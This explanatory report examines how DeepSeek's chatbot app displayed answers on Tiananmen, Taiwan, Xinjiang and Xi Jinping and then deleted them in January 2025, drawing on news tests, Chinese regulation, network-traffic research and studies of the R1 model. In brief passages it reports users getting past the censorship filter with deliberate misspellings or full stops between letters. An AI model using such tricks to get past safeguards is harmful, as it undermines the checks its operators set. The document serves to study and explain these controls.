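# DeepSeek's app deleting its answers on Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, January 2025

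## What was DeepSeek's app, and why were so many people testing it in late January 2025?

In late January 2025, people testing DeepSeek, a free chatbot app from a Chinese company of the same name, saw it write answers on politically sensitive subjects and then delete them. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app displayed text on the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a fixed message: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Meyer (2025) described this in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, published by Fortune on 27 January, when the app ranked first in Apple's US store. Meyer added that many social media users had reported the same thing on other subjects.

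Much of the coverage conflated three kinds of behaviour. In a deletion, the app shows answer text and then replaces it with a fixed message, or stock deflection. Only a deletion shows the user that the software first produced a different answer. In a flat refusal, no answer text appears. Sometimes the app gave a complete answer that repeated Beijing's position, as when it told the Hong Kong Free Press that Taiwan had "always been an inalienable part" of China, in tests that Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) republished.

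### The company and its two models

Liang Wenfeng, a computer science graduate, founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek’s newest model surpasses OpenAI’s o1 in ‘reasoning’ tasks* (2024), the fund wanted language models to improve its trading, while DeepSeek's stated aim was to build "superintelligent" AI.

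In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model that answers questions, drafts letters and writes code. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers, which helps most with mathematics and programming. R1 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model (DeepSeek, 2025). Both models have open weights, meaning that the company published the files needed to run them without the app. R1 is far too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1.

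Most people used the app or the website rather than these files. When DeepSeek (2025) announced the app on 15 January, it promised a free service with no advertisements or in-app purchases, running on V3, with web search and a "Deep-Think" mode. From 20 January that mode ran R1 on both the website and the app, according to the company's press release (in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*). Two people could therefore put the same question to the same app and get answers from different models, depending on whether they had turned on Deep-Think.

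### Why text appears before the answer is finished

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer isn't complete until the last step.

A company can hold a chatbot's answer back until it is complete, or stream it by sending each piece to the screen as it is generated. Chatbots generally stream their answers because a long one may take many seconds, and an empty screen looks like a fault. With streaming, any check on the whole answer comes after the user has read most of it.

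R1 also shows its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1, the American reasoning model that DeepSeek built R1 to match, kept its full working hidden, so for many users DeepSeek's traces were the first they had seen. Some traces referred openly to censorship. In a short post on 23 January, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced a trace on Xinjiang that Jon Keegan had seen, which included the line "I can't reference external reports critical of China" (Willison (2025)). The app could also delete the trace. For Sherwood News' *A free powerful Chinese AI model just dropped*, a reporter asked the chatbot about its guidelines on political content. The reporter read a trace about how "cautious" the chatbot's earlier answers had been, until the trace disappeared and the stock deflection replaced it.

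Such lines suggest that DeepSeek's training had left R1 with its own tendency to avoid some subjects, whatever other software may have filtered its answers. But the model generates the trace just as it generates its answers, so a sentence there about what it may not mention is not a copy of company rules.

### From release to first place

Sources disagree on when the app came out. SBS's *What is DeepSeek?* cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which dates the release to 10 January. Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) reports an official launch on 13 January, for iPhones only, and DeepSeek's own notice of 15 January lists the app in both Apple's and Google's stores. These dates fit a release in stages, with the announcement last. Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (2025) dates the debut to 25 January, which cannot be right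 if DeepSeek had advertised the app ten days earlier.

R1 followed on 20 January, and within a week the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. It then topped Google's US store. By 28 January it led both companies' charts in Hong Kong, and on 6 February Krebs on Security reported that it was still among the top three free downloads for Apple and Google devices.

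A fall in the stock market brought the Chinese chatbot into the general news. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending, and investors began to doubt that the industry would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. On Monday 27 January, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% and lost about $593 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

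The service struggled to handle the attention. Users could not log in to the website, and the interface that connects other companies' software to the models had faults. SBS reported that Monday's outages were DeepSeek's longest in about 90 days. The company also restricted new registrations after what it described as a large-scale attack on its systems. BBC's *Is China's AI tool DeepSeek as good as it seems?* found the app often quick but "groaning under the weight" of new users.

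Many of those newcomers were already thinking about Chinese censorship. Earlier that month, TikTok had briefly shut down in the United States, and hundreds of thousands of its users had moved to the Chinese app RedNote, where, Meyer recalled, they found many topics off-limits. Asking about Tiananmen was an obvious thing to try on the next Chinese app, since it took a few seconds and a deletion made a good screen recording.

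So the crowd explains why so many people saw the behaviour in the same few days. It says nothing about when the behaviour started.

### Reports from November and December 2024

DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its website on 20 November 2024, two months before the full release. There was no app yet. *DeepSeek's First Reasoning Model R1-Lite-Preview Beats OpenAI o1 Performance*, a Slashdot news item, reported that the preview was available only through the web chatbot.

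Users immediately asked about forbidden subjects, and they mostly described flat refusals. SiliconANGLE reported that the chatbot consistently said it was "not sure how to approach this type of question" when asked about Tiananmen, Xi Jinping's relations with Donald Trump or a possible invasion of Taiwan. The chatbot immediately refused to answer a Slashdot commenter's question about Tiananmen, then refused again when the commenter asked which topics were forbidden.

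A different account from that week appears in the LessWrong forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024). A commenter had been asking the preview about matters sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. In one chat, the chatbot displayed two lines of an answer, saying roughly that people had likened Winnie the Pooh to some public figure, then replaced them with a message beginning "Sorry". (People use the bear to mock Xi, and Chinese censors block it.) The comment was posted no later than 21 November, the date of a stored copy of the page. Another comment in the thread recommends a deliberate misspelling to get past the block, because with the correct spelling "a circuit breaker will kick in".

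This is one person's recollection of one chat, and the commenter quoted the vanished lines only approximately, so it cannot show how often the preview deleted answers. But the commenter was writing in November, before the January stories, and described the same sequence of some lines of answer, an abrupt replacement and an apology. On this evidence, deletion was already happening on DeepSeek's website more than nine weeks before the app reached first place.

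V3 came out in the last week of December and prompted another round of tests. The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024) describes a model that gave a sanitised history of Tiananmen, changed the subject to China's achievements and ended on "stability and harmony". It was most dismissive of questions about Xi, but freely criticised Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and North Korea. An update the next day added that users could get franker answers by having the model put full stops between letters. The article mentions no answer that appeared and then vanished, which may mean that deletions were rare in December, or only that its testers did not see one.

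### The censored subjects

Meyer counts the silence about Tiananmen among the most notorious cases of Chinese censorship. In June 1989 the Chinese army put down pro-democracy protests in Beijing. According to the BBC, the government has acknowledged 200 civilian deaths, while other estimates range from hundreds to many thousands. The Communist Party has tried since then to remove the event from public memory. Batke and Edelson observe in *Service-Level Censorship* that this has gone so far that the authorities cannot even print it on a list of banned topics.

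Taiwan governs itself and has its own military and currency, but Beijing regards it as a breakaway province that must be united with the mainland, by force if necessary. Any answer that treats Taiwan as a country therefore contradicts a central claim of the Chinese state. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the state, and censors try to block ridicule of him as well as criticism. In Xinjiang, in the north-west, researchers and journalists have documented the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The government calls the camps vocational training centres. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on Chinese chatbots, found that Alibaba's model Qwen used the same term and described talk of concentration camps as "baseless speculation".

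### The rules for chatbots

China leaves most day-to-day censorship to the companies that run online services. Batke and Edelson explain that the state can hold a company liable for illegal content even if the company didn't know beforehand that it was illegal, and that the state provides no complete list of banned terms. Companies compile their own lists, and they have good reason to block too much when they are unsure what is banned.

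China's main regulation for chatbots in January 2025 was the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues, and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, encourages separatism or damages the country's image. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it or remove it. The provider must then correct the fault, for instance by training the model further, and report to the authorities. The article does not require a company to erase an answer in front of the user, but a service that streams its answers and detects forbidden text halfway through has few other ways to comply.

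In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a technical document that set numerical requirements for these duties. A provider has to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first bank and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refused every question about China would fail. This gives companies a reason to train their models to give approved answers on some subjects and refuse to discuss others. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, later adopted most of the document's content, but it took effect on 1 November 2025, too late to apply to the app in January.

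The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and do not require companies to censor what they show users elsewhere. DeepSeek did so anyway. According to Meyer, most people around the world would be using the version hosted in China. Similarly, according to Batke and Edelson, Microsoft's search engine Bing withheld politically sensitive search suggestions from users in the United States and Canada, as well as in China, as late as 2022.

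DeepSeek was not the first Chinese chatbot to avoid these subjects. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, opened its Ernie Bot to the public in August 2023. Michael Caster of the free-expression group Article 19 told Meyer that DeepSeek's censorship was "in line with" what observers had noted at Ernie's release, when it refused to answer prompts on Tiananmen or on Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. His comparison covers only refusals, not the deletion of answers already displayed.

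## What did users and reporters see the app do?

### The recordings on Reddit and X

In the best-described recording, which came from Reddit, a user asked the app, "What famous picture has a man with grocery bags in front of tanks?" The picture is Tank Man, a photograph of an unidentified man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing in June 1989. According to PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), the app named the photograph, then got as far as "It was taken on June 5, 1989, during the Tiananmen" before the text broke off and the stock deflection about its "current scope" appeared instead. PetaPixel got the same result in its own test. Tangermann wrote in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre, Then Gets Caught* that the text in the recording disappeared "moments later", but neither outlet gives a time in seconds.

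The user had not mentioned Tiananmen or 1989. Both first appeared in the app's answer, which broke off just after the word "Tiananmen".

On 26 January, Rohan Paul shared the exchange on X and credited Reddit. Know Your Meme's *DeepSeek* (2025), an entry on a site that catalogues internet trends, dates a Reddit screen recording about Tiananmen to 25 January and counts more than 9,800 upvotes and 700 comments in two days. This is probably the same clip, but the entry does not give the question the user asked. A day earlier, another X user had posted the app censoring itself in real time on Xi Jinping, which drew over 16,000 likes in three days.

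Tangermann also collected written reports from Reddit. One user wrote that, when asked whether Taiwan was its own country, the app gave the answer ChatGPT would and "right after replaced it" with a message the user remembered only roughly. Another asked about criticisms of the Chinese government and got a fixed message suggesting a chat about mathematics and coding. Adding Xi's name to the question made no difference.

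Hope Talbot's Daily Dot article *Chinese chatbot DeepSeek criticized for censorship on Tiananmen Square, Taiwan* describes a case on X in which a user asked the app, "Is Taiwan a country?" The app gave several replies suggesting that Taiwan is part of China, then deleted those too, even though they matched Beijing's position.

BGR's *Here's Another Reason Not To Use DeepSeek AI* (2025) retells the longest user account, which came from a Guardian reader in Mexico. The reader, using an Android phone, asked whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app first displayed its reasoning, which listed points to consider, including Beijing's crackdown on protests in Hong Kong and the "persecution of human rights lawyers", and a note to "avoid any biased language". Its answer then called the state the "primary threat" to free speech in China and said it "actively suppresses dissent".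 The app stopped in the middle of a sentence, removed everything and suggested talking about mathematics instead.

These posts cannot show how common deletions were, because users had little reason to film a plain refusal and the posts that spread were the ones that showed an answer disappearing.

### Two tests in detail

Reporters who tested the app in the last days of January chose their questions in advance and usually published the ordinary results along with the striking ones, so their findings were more mixed.

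The news agency AFP asked the app to detail the allegations of human rights abuses by Beijing in Xinjiang. According to AFP's report, which the Taipei Times printed, the app accurately listed many of the claims that rights groups have made, from forced labour to "mass internment and indoctrination". After a couple of seconds, the app replaced the list with a message that the question was "beyond my current scope" and a suggestion to talk about something else.

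AFP's question named the region and explicitly asked for accusations against the Chinese government, yet the app began to answer it. The text stayed up long enough for AFP to judge its accuracy, so it was more than a stray phrase. Whatever produced the answer had the information and presented it fairly. AFP does not say which model it used or what language it asked in.

In *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship*, an analysis for CNN, McCarthy compares how DeepSeek's R1 model responded in English and Chinese to the query "what happened on June 4, 1989 in Beijing". In English, it began to describe the events, including a "military crackdown", then erased the description and showed a message that it was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet". In Chinese, it displayed only an immediate apology for not knowing how to answer. On Baidu's search engine, the query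 led to articles noting that 4 June is the 155th day of the year, or to a state media article about "counter-revolutionary riots".

The same question to R1 led to a deleted answer in English and a flat refusal in Chinese. Someone who asked only in Chinese would have seen no sign that R1 could write about the crackdown.

McCarthy then asked R1 what had happened in Hong Kong in 2019, the year of the pro-democracy protests. R1 gave a detailed overview, which in at least one test included the conclusion that the National Security Law, which Beijing imposed afterwards, had caused a "significant erosion of civil liberties". The app erased these answers as well, sometimes partway through and sometimes shortly after they were finished.

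### The wider set of tests

*What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has the broadest comparison, with questions in Chinese and English on subjects from Taiwan's elections to its food. Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, published two sets of tests, *What does DeepSeek say about the South China Sea?* (2025) and, later that week, *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* The Associated Press gave DeepSeek and ChatGPT the same questions, and Euronews published the results in *Chinese AI DeepSeek 'censors' sensitive questions on China when compared to rivals* (2025).

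The table lists ten results from these and other tests. "Official line" means an answer that repeated Beijing's position.

| Test | Question | Language and model | What appeared | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Meyer) | The historical significance of Tiananmen Square | Language not stated; R1 | Text about the massacre | "Beyond my current scope" message |
| BBC | What happened on 4 June 1989 in China | English; model not stated | A refusal from the start | Nothing |
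| AFP (Taipei Times) | Allegations of abuses in Xinjiang | Neither stated | An accurate list of allegations | "Beyond my current scope" message |
| CNN (McCarthy) | What happened on 4 June 1989 in Beijing | English; R1 | The start of an account | "Not sure how to approach" message |
| CNN (McCarthy) | The same | Chinese; R1 | An immediate apology | Nothing |
| Deutsche Welle (Li) | Is Taiwan a sovereign state? | English; model not stated | A 662-word analysis | "Let's talk about something else" |
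| Deutsche Welle (Li) | The same | Chinese; model not stated | Official line | Nothing |
| Hong Kong Free Press (Global Voices) | Whether Taiwan is a country | Neither stated | Official line | Nothing |
| Radio Free Asia | Whether Taiwan is part of China | English; model not stated | Official line | Nothing |
| Radio Free Asia | The same | Chinese; model not stated | A similar answer, briefly | A request to change the topic |

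### Three fixed messages

In English, the app used three standard refusals. The most common was "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Another began "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet." and continued "Let's chat about math, coding, and logic problems instead!" The most formal began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." and continued "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses."

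The "current scope" and "math, coding" messages sometimes replaced an answer that the user had begun to read and sometimes appeared alone. The BBC, AFP and Radio Free Asia received the "helpful and harmless" message when they asked about 4 June 1989. The art magazine Hyperallergic received it when it asked who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, a test reported in *"Who Is Ai Weiwei?" DeepSeek Refuses to Say*. All four outlets received the message as a flat refusal, and none saw it replace an answer already on the screen.

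A single session could produce more than one refusal message. When Radio Free Asia asked "What is the South China Sea?", the app described the sea's geography, then China's claim to most of it and the 2016 ruling in The Hague that the claim had no legal basis. The app then replaced that answer with the "current scope" message. It responded to further questions about China's artificial islands, the Second Thomas Shoal and the dispute with the Philippines with the "math, coding" message.

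### Results by subject

None of these testers got a full account of the Tiananmen crackdown that stayed on the screen, but the app withheld it in different ways. The BBC, AFP and Radio Free Asia got flat refusals in English, while Fortune and CNN saw R1 write something and then delete it. Three newsrooms tried in Chinese. CNN got the immediate apology. Deutsche Welle saw the app start an answer and then replace it with the stock deflection, in both Chinese and English. Radio Free Asia got a long reply about learning from history and realising the "Chinese dream", which avoided the crackdown.

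Some apparent refusals may have been deletions. The Associated Press, the Hong Kong Free Press and the Independent (Cuthbertson, 2025, *How DeepSeek users are forcing the AI to reveal the truth*) all quote the "current scope" message as the app's reply on Tiananmen, and none mentions any text before it. But the deleted answer that Fortune reported ended with the same message, so a reporter who copied only what remained on the screen would have recorded a refusal.

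Li got all three outcomes in one set of tests on Taiwan. Asked in English about sovereignty, the app described the island's own government, military and democratic institutions, then deleted the answer seconds after finishing it. Li then asked four more political questions in both English and Chinese. The app answered all four at length in English, but removed its reply on Taiwan's political parties within two seconds. In Chinese, it ignored three of the questions and answered the one about parties only with slogans about national rejuvenation.

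The app also repeated the Chinese government's line when asked about harmless subjects. When Li asked in Chinese for food recommendations, it wrote a paragraph linking Taiwanese cooking to "the excellent traditional culture of the Chinese nation". Its English answer was a 740-word guide to night markets and desserts. When Hyperallergic asked in English for museum recommendations in Taiwan, the app called the island an "inalienable part of China" and referred to museums in mainland China, including the Palace Museum in Beijing.

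When AFP asked about Taiwan, the app wrote that "many people" on the island consider it a sovereign nation, then deleted the answer. It also deleted its answer on whether Taiwan was part of China. But when AFP asked whether Taiwan and China would be reunified, the app answered that efforts towards independence were "doomed to fail", and it did not delete that answer.

Two reports describe the app deleting the Chinese government's own position. One came from the X user whose pro-Beijing replies vanished. The other came from Radio Free Asia, which asked in both English and Chinese whether Taiwan was part of China. The app gave the official line in English and left it up, but deleted a similar answer in Chinese. AFP's results, by contrast, are consistent with the app deleting answers Beijing would dislike and keeping those it would approve of.

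On Xinjiang, AFP, Fortune and Deutsche Welle all saw detailed answers disappear. Li's English answer ran to 677 words and used terms such as "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", while the Chinese answer described the camps as vocational training centres with "widespread support from all ethnic groups". When Radio Free Asia asked whether China was responsible for genocide against the Uyghurs, the app dismissed the charge as "baseless slander", and that reply stayed on the screen. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since the app would have to list allegations when asked for them but could answer an accusation with a denial.

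The app refused most questions about Xi Jinping immediately. It gave AFP a detailed account of Donald Trump, including criticism, but when asked for the same about Xi, it suggested talking about something else. It also declined to answer when Cuthbertson asked "Who is Xi Jinping?" and when Radio Free Asia asked whether he was a dictator. Li found that it would not discuss Xi in either language. The app sometimes deleted answers about Xi instead, as the X post of 24 January shows. When AFP asked more broadly about China's leadership, the app praised the leadership's part in the country's "rapid rise".

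### How far the results can be trusted

There is no reasonable doubt that the app deleted answers, because several newsrooms independently saw it happen on several subjects, and users filmed it. No outlet asked enough questions, or repeated the same one often enough, to work out how often it happened. Hyperallergic's test had only 12 questions.

Most reports also don't say whether Deep-Think, the mode that ran R1, was on. Meyer and McCarthy specify R1, and the trace in the Guardian reader's account suggests the same model. The setting matters because McCarthy found that V3 gave different answers from R1, some of them closer to Beijing's position.

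Reporters and users got conflicting results on Hong Kong. McCarthy used R1, which wrote critically about the events of 2019 and then erased its answers. The Hong Kong Free Press asked what happened in the city that year and got an answer that defended the government's "necessary legal measures" and stayed on screen. AFP got an answer that blamed the unrest on a "very small number of people with ulterior motives". The choice of model may explain the difference, but neither news outlet says which one it used.

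Other contradictions are harder to explain. Hyperallergic could not get the app to say who Ai Weiwei was, yet Li received a clear 700-word answer in English about Ai's activism and the party's treatment of him, and does not report that the app deleted it. Testers also got different results when they asked about Winnie the Pooh, a byword for Xi. Cuthbertson got no answer. The Associated Press, whose question appears in ETV Bharat's *DeepSeek Faces Self-Censorship Issues When Asked About China* (2025), got an answer that described a beloved character, then turned abruptly to the government's work for a "wholesome cyberspace".

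The language of the questions does not explain these differences either. The answers Li received in English were generally fuller and more likely to be deleted, while those in Chinese kept to the official line, but Radio Free Asia found the reverse when it asked about Taiwan.

Ordinary faults could also look like censorship. When Radio Free Asia asked whether Tibet was part of China, it lost its connection to DeepSeek and could not reconnect for about half an hour. Its reporters could not confirm the cause, and the service had outages that week. After they reconnected, the app answered that Tibet had been "an inseparable part of China since ancient times".

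## Why did the app write an answer before deleting it?

The app displayed answers before DeepSeek had finished checking them. While the model's answer was appearing piece by piece, a service filter, software that runs separately from the model, could still reject it and make the page remove it. The best evidence comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper that Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS network security conference in February 2026. They recorded the traffic between DeepSeek's servers and a web browser, which contains the signal that ends a blocked answer.

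### From question to deletion

The user's question first goes to DeepSeek's servers, where a filter can stop it before the model writes anything (an input block). If the question passes, the server streams the model's answer in small messages over a connection that stays open until the answer ends.

The final message includes the reason the text ended. DeepSeek's documentation for programmers, *Chat Completions API*, defines the signal "stop" as a natural end to the answer. The signal "content_filter" means that the service left out content "due to a flag from our content filters". OpenAI defines both signals in the same words, so neither is unique to China.

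On DeepSeek's website, a normal answer usually ended with the signal "stop". When the output was blocked, the signal "content_filter" arrived after some or all of the text, and the page replaced the displayed text with an error message. That message was therefore not a continuation of the model's answer, which is why an essay could suddenly turn into "Let's talk about something else".

### Why the filter did not check first

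Checking a whole answer before showing it makes the user wait. Suppose a model writes 30 tokens a second and an answer runs to 600 tokens. If the company holds back the text until a filter has read all of it, the user waits at least 20 seconds. Releasing the text in checked blocks of 60 tokens cuts the wait to about two seconds, but the filter then has to check each block before the rest is written. An answer may open with harmless geography and reach a forbidden subject in its fifth paragraph, when the first four are already on the screen.

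A company can also show text immediately and filter it afterward. Microsoft announced such an option for the OpenAI models it hosts, with text "returned immediately without being buffered first".

DeepSeek's app must have worked similarly, since users could read answers before it removed them. The delay varied. In the Tank Man recording, the text broke off mid-sentence, while Deutsche Welle saw an answer about Taiwan vanish seconds after it was complete. The first case looks like a check that runs while the model is writing. The second could be a slower version of the same check or a separate review of the finished answer.

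### What the network traffic showed

Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, Baidu's chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 questions that might trigger censorship. They put each question into English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), making 240 versions.

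Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every version into each website five times, with realistic pauses between keystrokes and a new chat for each question. It saved the answer the page displayed. The researchers also decrypted and recorded what the server sent, so they could compare the two.

DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once, 28 in English and 30 in each Chinese script. It produced 230 blocks in 1,200 runs, or about one in five, and 62.2% of the blocks were output blocks. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 versions at least once, and Doubao blocked 14.

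When DeepSeek blocked its output, the text that had already reached the user's device was on average nearly as long as a full answer, although the length varied widely. This would explain how people in January could read and film so much of an answer before the app removed it.

The researchers had web search switched on, so the filter could also act after a search. DeepSeek occasionally sent its search results and then "content_filter", before any of the answer. When DeepSeek completed a search, it gave an unblocked answer only 22.4% of the time, compared with 88.3% when it skipped the search. In 33 runs the search results included a Wikipedia link, and 27 of those runs ended in an output block. This may be because the model repeated foreign reporting it found online, or because DeepSeek searched more often on the most sensitive questions. Users in January could turn search on or off, so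 this setting may account for some of the differences between their results.

### Two questions, two kinds of block

DeepSeek's input filter let through the question "Who is the leader of China?", which contains no forbidden name. But any correct answer has to name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek deleted its answer in at least four of the five runs in each of the three written forms.

When asked in Chinese, in either simplified or traditional characters, DeepSeek blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" on input in all five runs, so the model wrote nothing. It did the same with "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which refers in code to 4 June by counting on from 31 May.

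All of DeepSeek's input blocks were this steady. A filter on questions checks the same words in every run, so it can easily give the same result. Answers change between runs because the choice of tokens varies, so a filter on answers may find a sensitive name in one run but not in the next. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions with output blocks had one in all five runs.

That difference could have caused much of the confusion in January. Suppose the filter catches 40% of the answers to some question. Two reporters who each ask that question once will get different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even if they use the same settings and make no mistakes.

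McCarthy's test for CNN also fits this explanation. The app apologized immediately in Chinese, as it would if the question were blocked on input, and deleted its answer in English, as it would if the answer were blocked on output. In March, the questions that DeepSeek blocked on input in English were largely different from those it blocked in Chinese.

Other January results fit less well. Deutsche Welle saw the app begin an answer about Tiananmen in Chinese, and Radio Free Asia got a long, evasive reply in Chinese, so an input filter can't have blocked either question. Perhaps the questions were worded differently enough to pass the filter, or DeepSeek tightened it before March.

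The testers' locations are a less likely explanation. Between 19 and 24 February, Ablove and colleagues ran their questions over public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and DeepSeek's input blocks were the same in all three places.

Reporters could not have worked out the cause from the screen alone. DeepSeek showed no warning or pop-up when it blocked an input, and the researchers needed to examine the network traffic to distinguish an input block from an output block or a refusal the model wrote.

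### Refusals written by the model

The model's training is the third source of refusals. A developer can train a model on examples of declining certain kinds of questions, and the model then generates similar refusals on its own. These refusals appear on screen like any other answer, with no signal from a filter.

Ablove and colleagues put the "helpful and harmless" message in this category. DeepSeek returned it 36 times, always in the same words, and each time the traffic contained a complete answer from the model. One question that triggered it was "What happened during the great leap forward?", about Mao Zedong's 1958 economic campaign, which led to a famine. These refusals were also inconsistent. Across the services, a question that triggered this type of refusal did so in about three out of five runs.

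The message must come from the model's training, although its fixed wording might suggest that it is stored on DeepSeek's servers. In *R1dacted*, a study of censorship in the R1 model itself, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) got the same two sentences when they asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The message also appeared in answers from the smaller distilled models.

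This explains why the four outlets that received the message in January all saw only a refusal. The model writes the message instead of an answer, so there is no earlier text to remove. The same behavior may also explain why the BBC got a refusal when CNN, asking almost the same question in English, saw an answer deleted. If the model declines in one run and answers in the next, the filter has an answer to delete only in the second. However, the BBC does not say which model it used, so the two tests may also have used different models.

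### DeepSeek's description of its filter

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, includes a safety report that partly describes the "risk control system" in the company's official service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to V3, with instructions to act as a "content safety manager" and judge the answer against eleven standards. The system uses the verdict to decide whether the exchange "should be retracted".

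The second standard requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another forbids teaching users how to bypass network restrictions. The description doesn't include the keywords, and none of the standards mentions Tiananmen, Taiwan or Xi. The description therefore confirms that DeepSeek built a system to withdraw answers, but the system's political use can only be inferred.

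A review that starts after a round of conversation ends would explain why some answers disappeared seconds after they were complete, but not why others broke off mid-sentence or why DeepSeek stopped some questions before the model wrote anything. Either the service had other checks that the paper leaves out, or the company changed the review system at some point. The paper does not say when DeepSeek introduced it.

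A language model judge would let the filter react to an answer's meaning as well as to particular words. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reached a similar conclusion after a later test on labour rights. In DeepSeek's description, however, a keyword in the question has to trigger the review.

DeepSeek also tested the filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. With the filter on, the share of questions rejected rose from 8.1% to 25.4% for V3 and from 5.6% to 27.3% for R1. The share of unsafe answers fell from 17.6% to 5.3% for V3 and from 25.2% to 8.5% for R1. The test had no category for Chinese politics, so the results don't measure how often the filter removed political answers.

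The filter is part of DeepSeek's service and is not included in the downloadable model. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (September 2025) reported that DeepSeek advised developers who use open models to add similar protections themselves.

Applying these findings to January still involves some guesswork. Ablove and colleagues tested V3 in a browser with search on, about six weeks after the app reached first place, whereas the best-documented deletions involved R1. There are good reasons to think the mechanism was the same. Meyer saw R1's answers disappear on the website as well as in the app, and DeepSeek describes the filter in its paper as part of the R1 service. But the traffic recordings date from March, and the company may have changed its filters by then.

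### Was the censorship only in the app?

If a filter on DeepSeek's servers did all the censoring, a copy of the model running elsewhere should answer freely. Meyer's test of a distilled model with eight billion parameters, run on a MacBook Pro, seemed to support this. The model answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs, and gave information about Xi. But it would not say whether Xi had done any bad things, a question it readily answered about Trump.

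That model, however, was a retrained version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and not R1. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of how freely the much larger model in the app would answer.

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 itself. They drew up 96 sensitive categories using an archive of deleted Chinese articles kept by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write others. To exclude requests that most chatbots would refuse on safety grounds, they dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful. They kept the remaining English questions that R1 censored, 10,030 in all.

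R1 gave a formulaic answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and refused in the other 2.7%. It skipped its usual reasoning in both. An app that filtered R1's answers would have had no obvious reason to delete most of these answers, since they already followed the official line.

The researchers had selected these questions for being censored, so the percentages show what form R1's censorship took but not how common it was. To measure how common it was, they had another model write 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. The lowest rate was 66.67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

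The censorship rate also varied by language. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi.

The six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same questions, which agrees with what Meyer saw on the laptop. In a further experiment, the researchers added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples and used it to train a small Qwen model. That model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Since a small share of censored answers can teach a model to censor, DeepSeek's own set of about 800,000 examples probably contained very few of them, which would explain the distilled models' low rate.

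V3's results fell in between. When run on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, it gave official-style answers to 12.92% of the 10,030 questions and refused 0.48%, mostly those about Tiananmen. The comparison is biased against R1, because the researchers had chosen the questions on which R1 did worst. McCarthy, who used DeepSeek's own service, found V3 closer to Beijing's position on some subjects.

If R1 followed the official line as often as Naseh and colleagues found in *R1dacted*, it is hard to explain why the R1 in the app, according to the January reports, wrote so frankly about Hong Kong and Xinjiang before the filter deleted its answers. The wording of the questions or the way the service ran the model could explain the difference, but neither the study nor the news reports settle the question.

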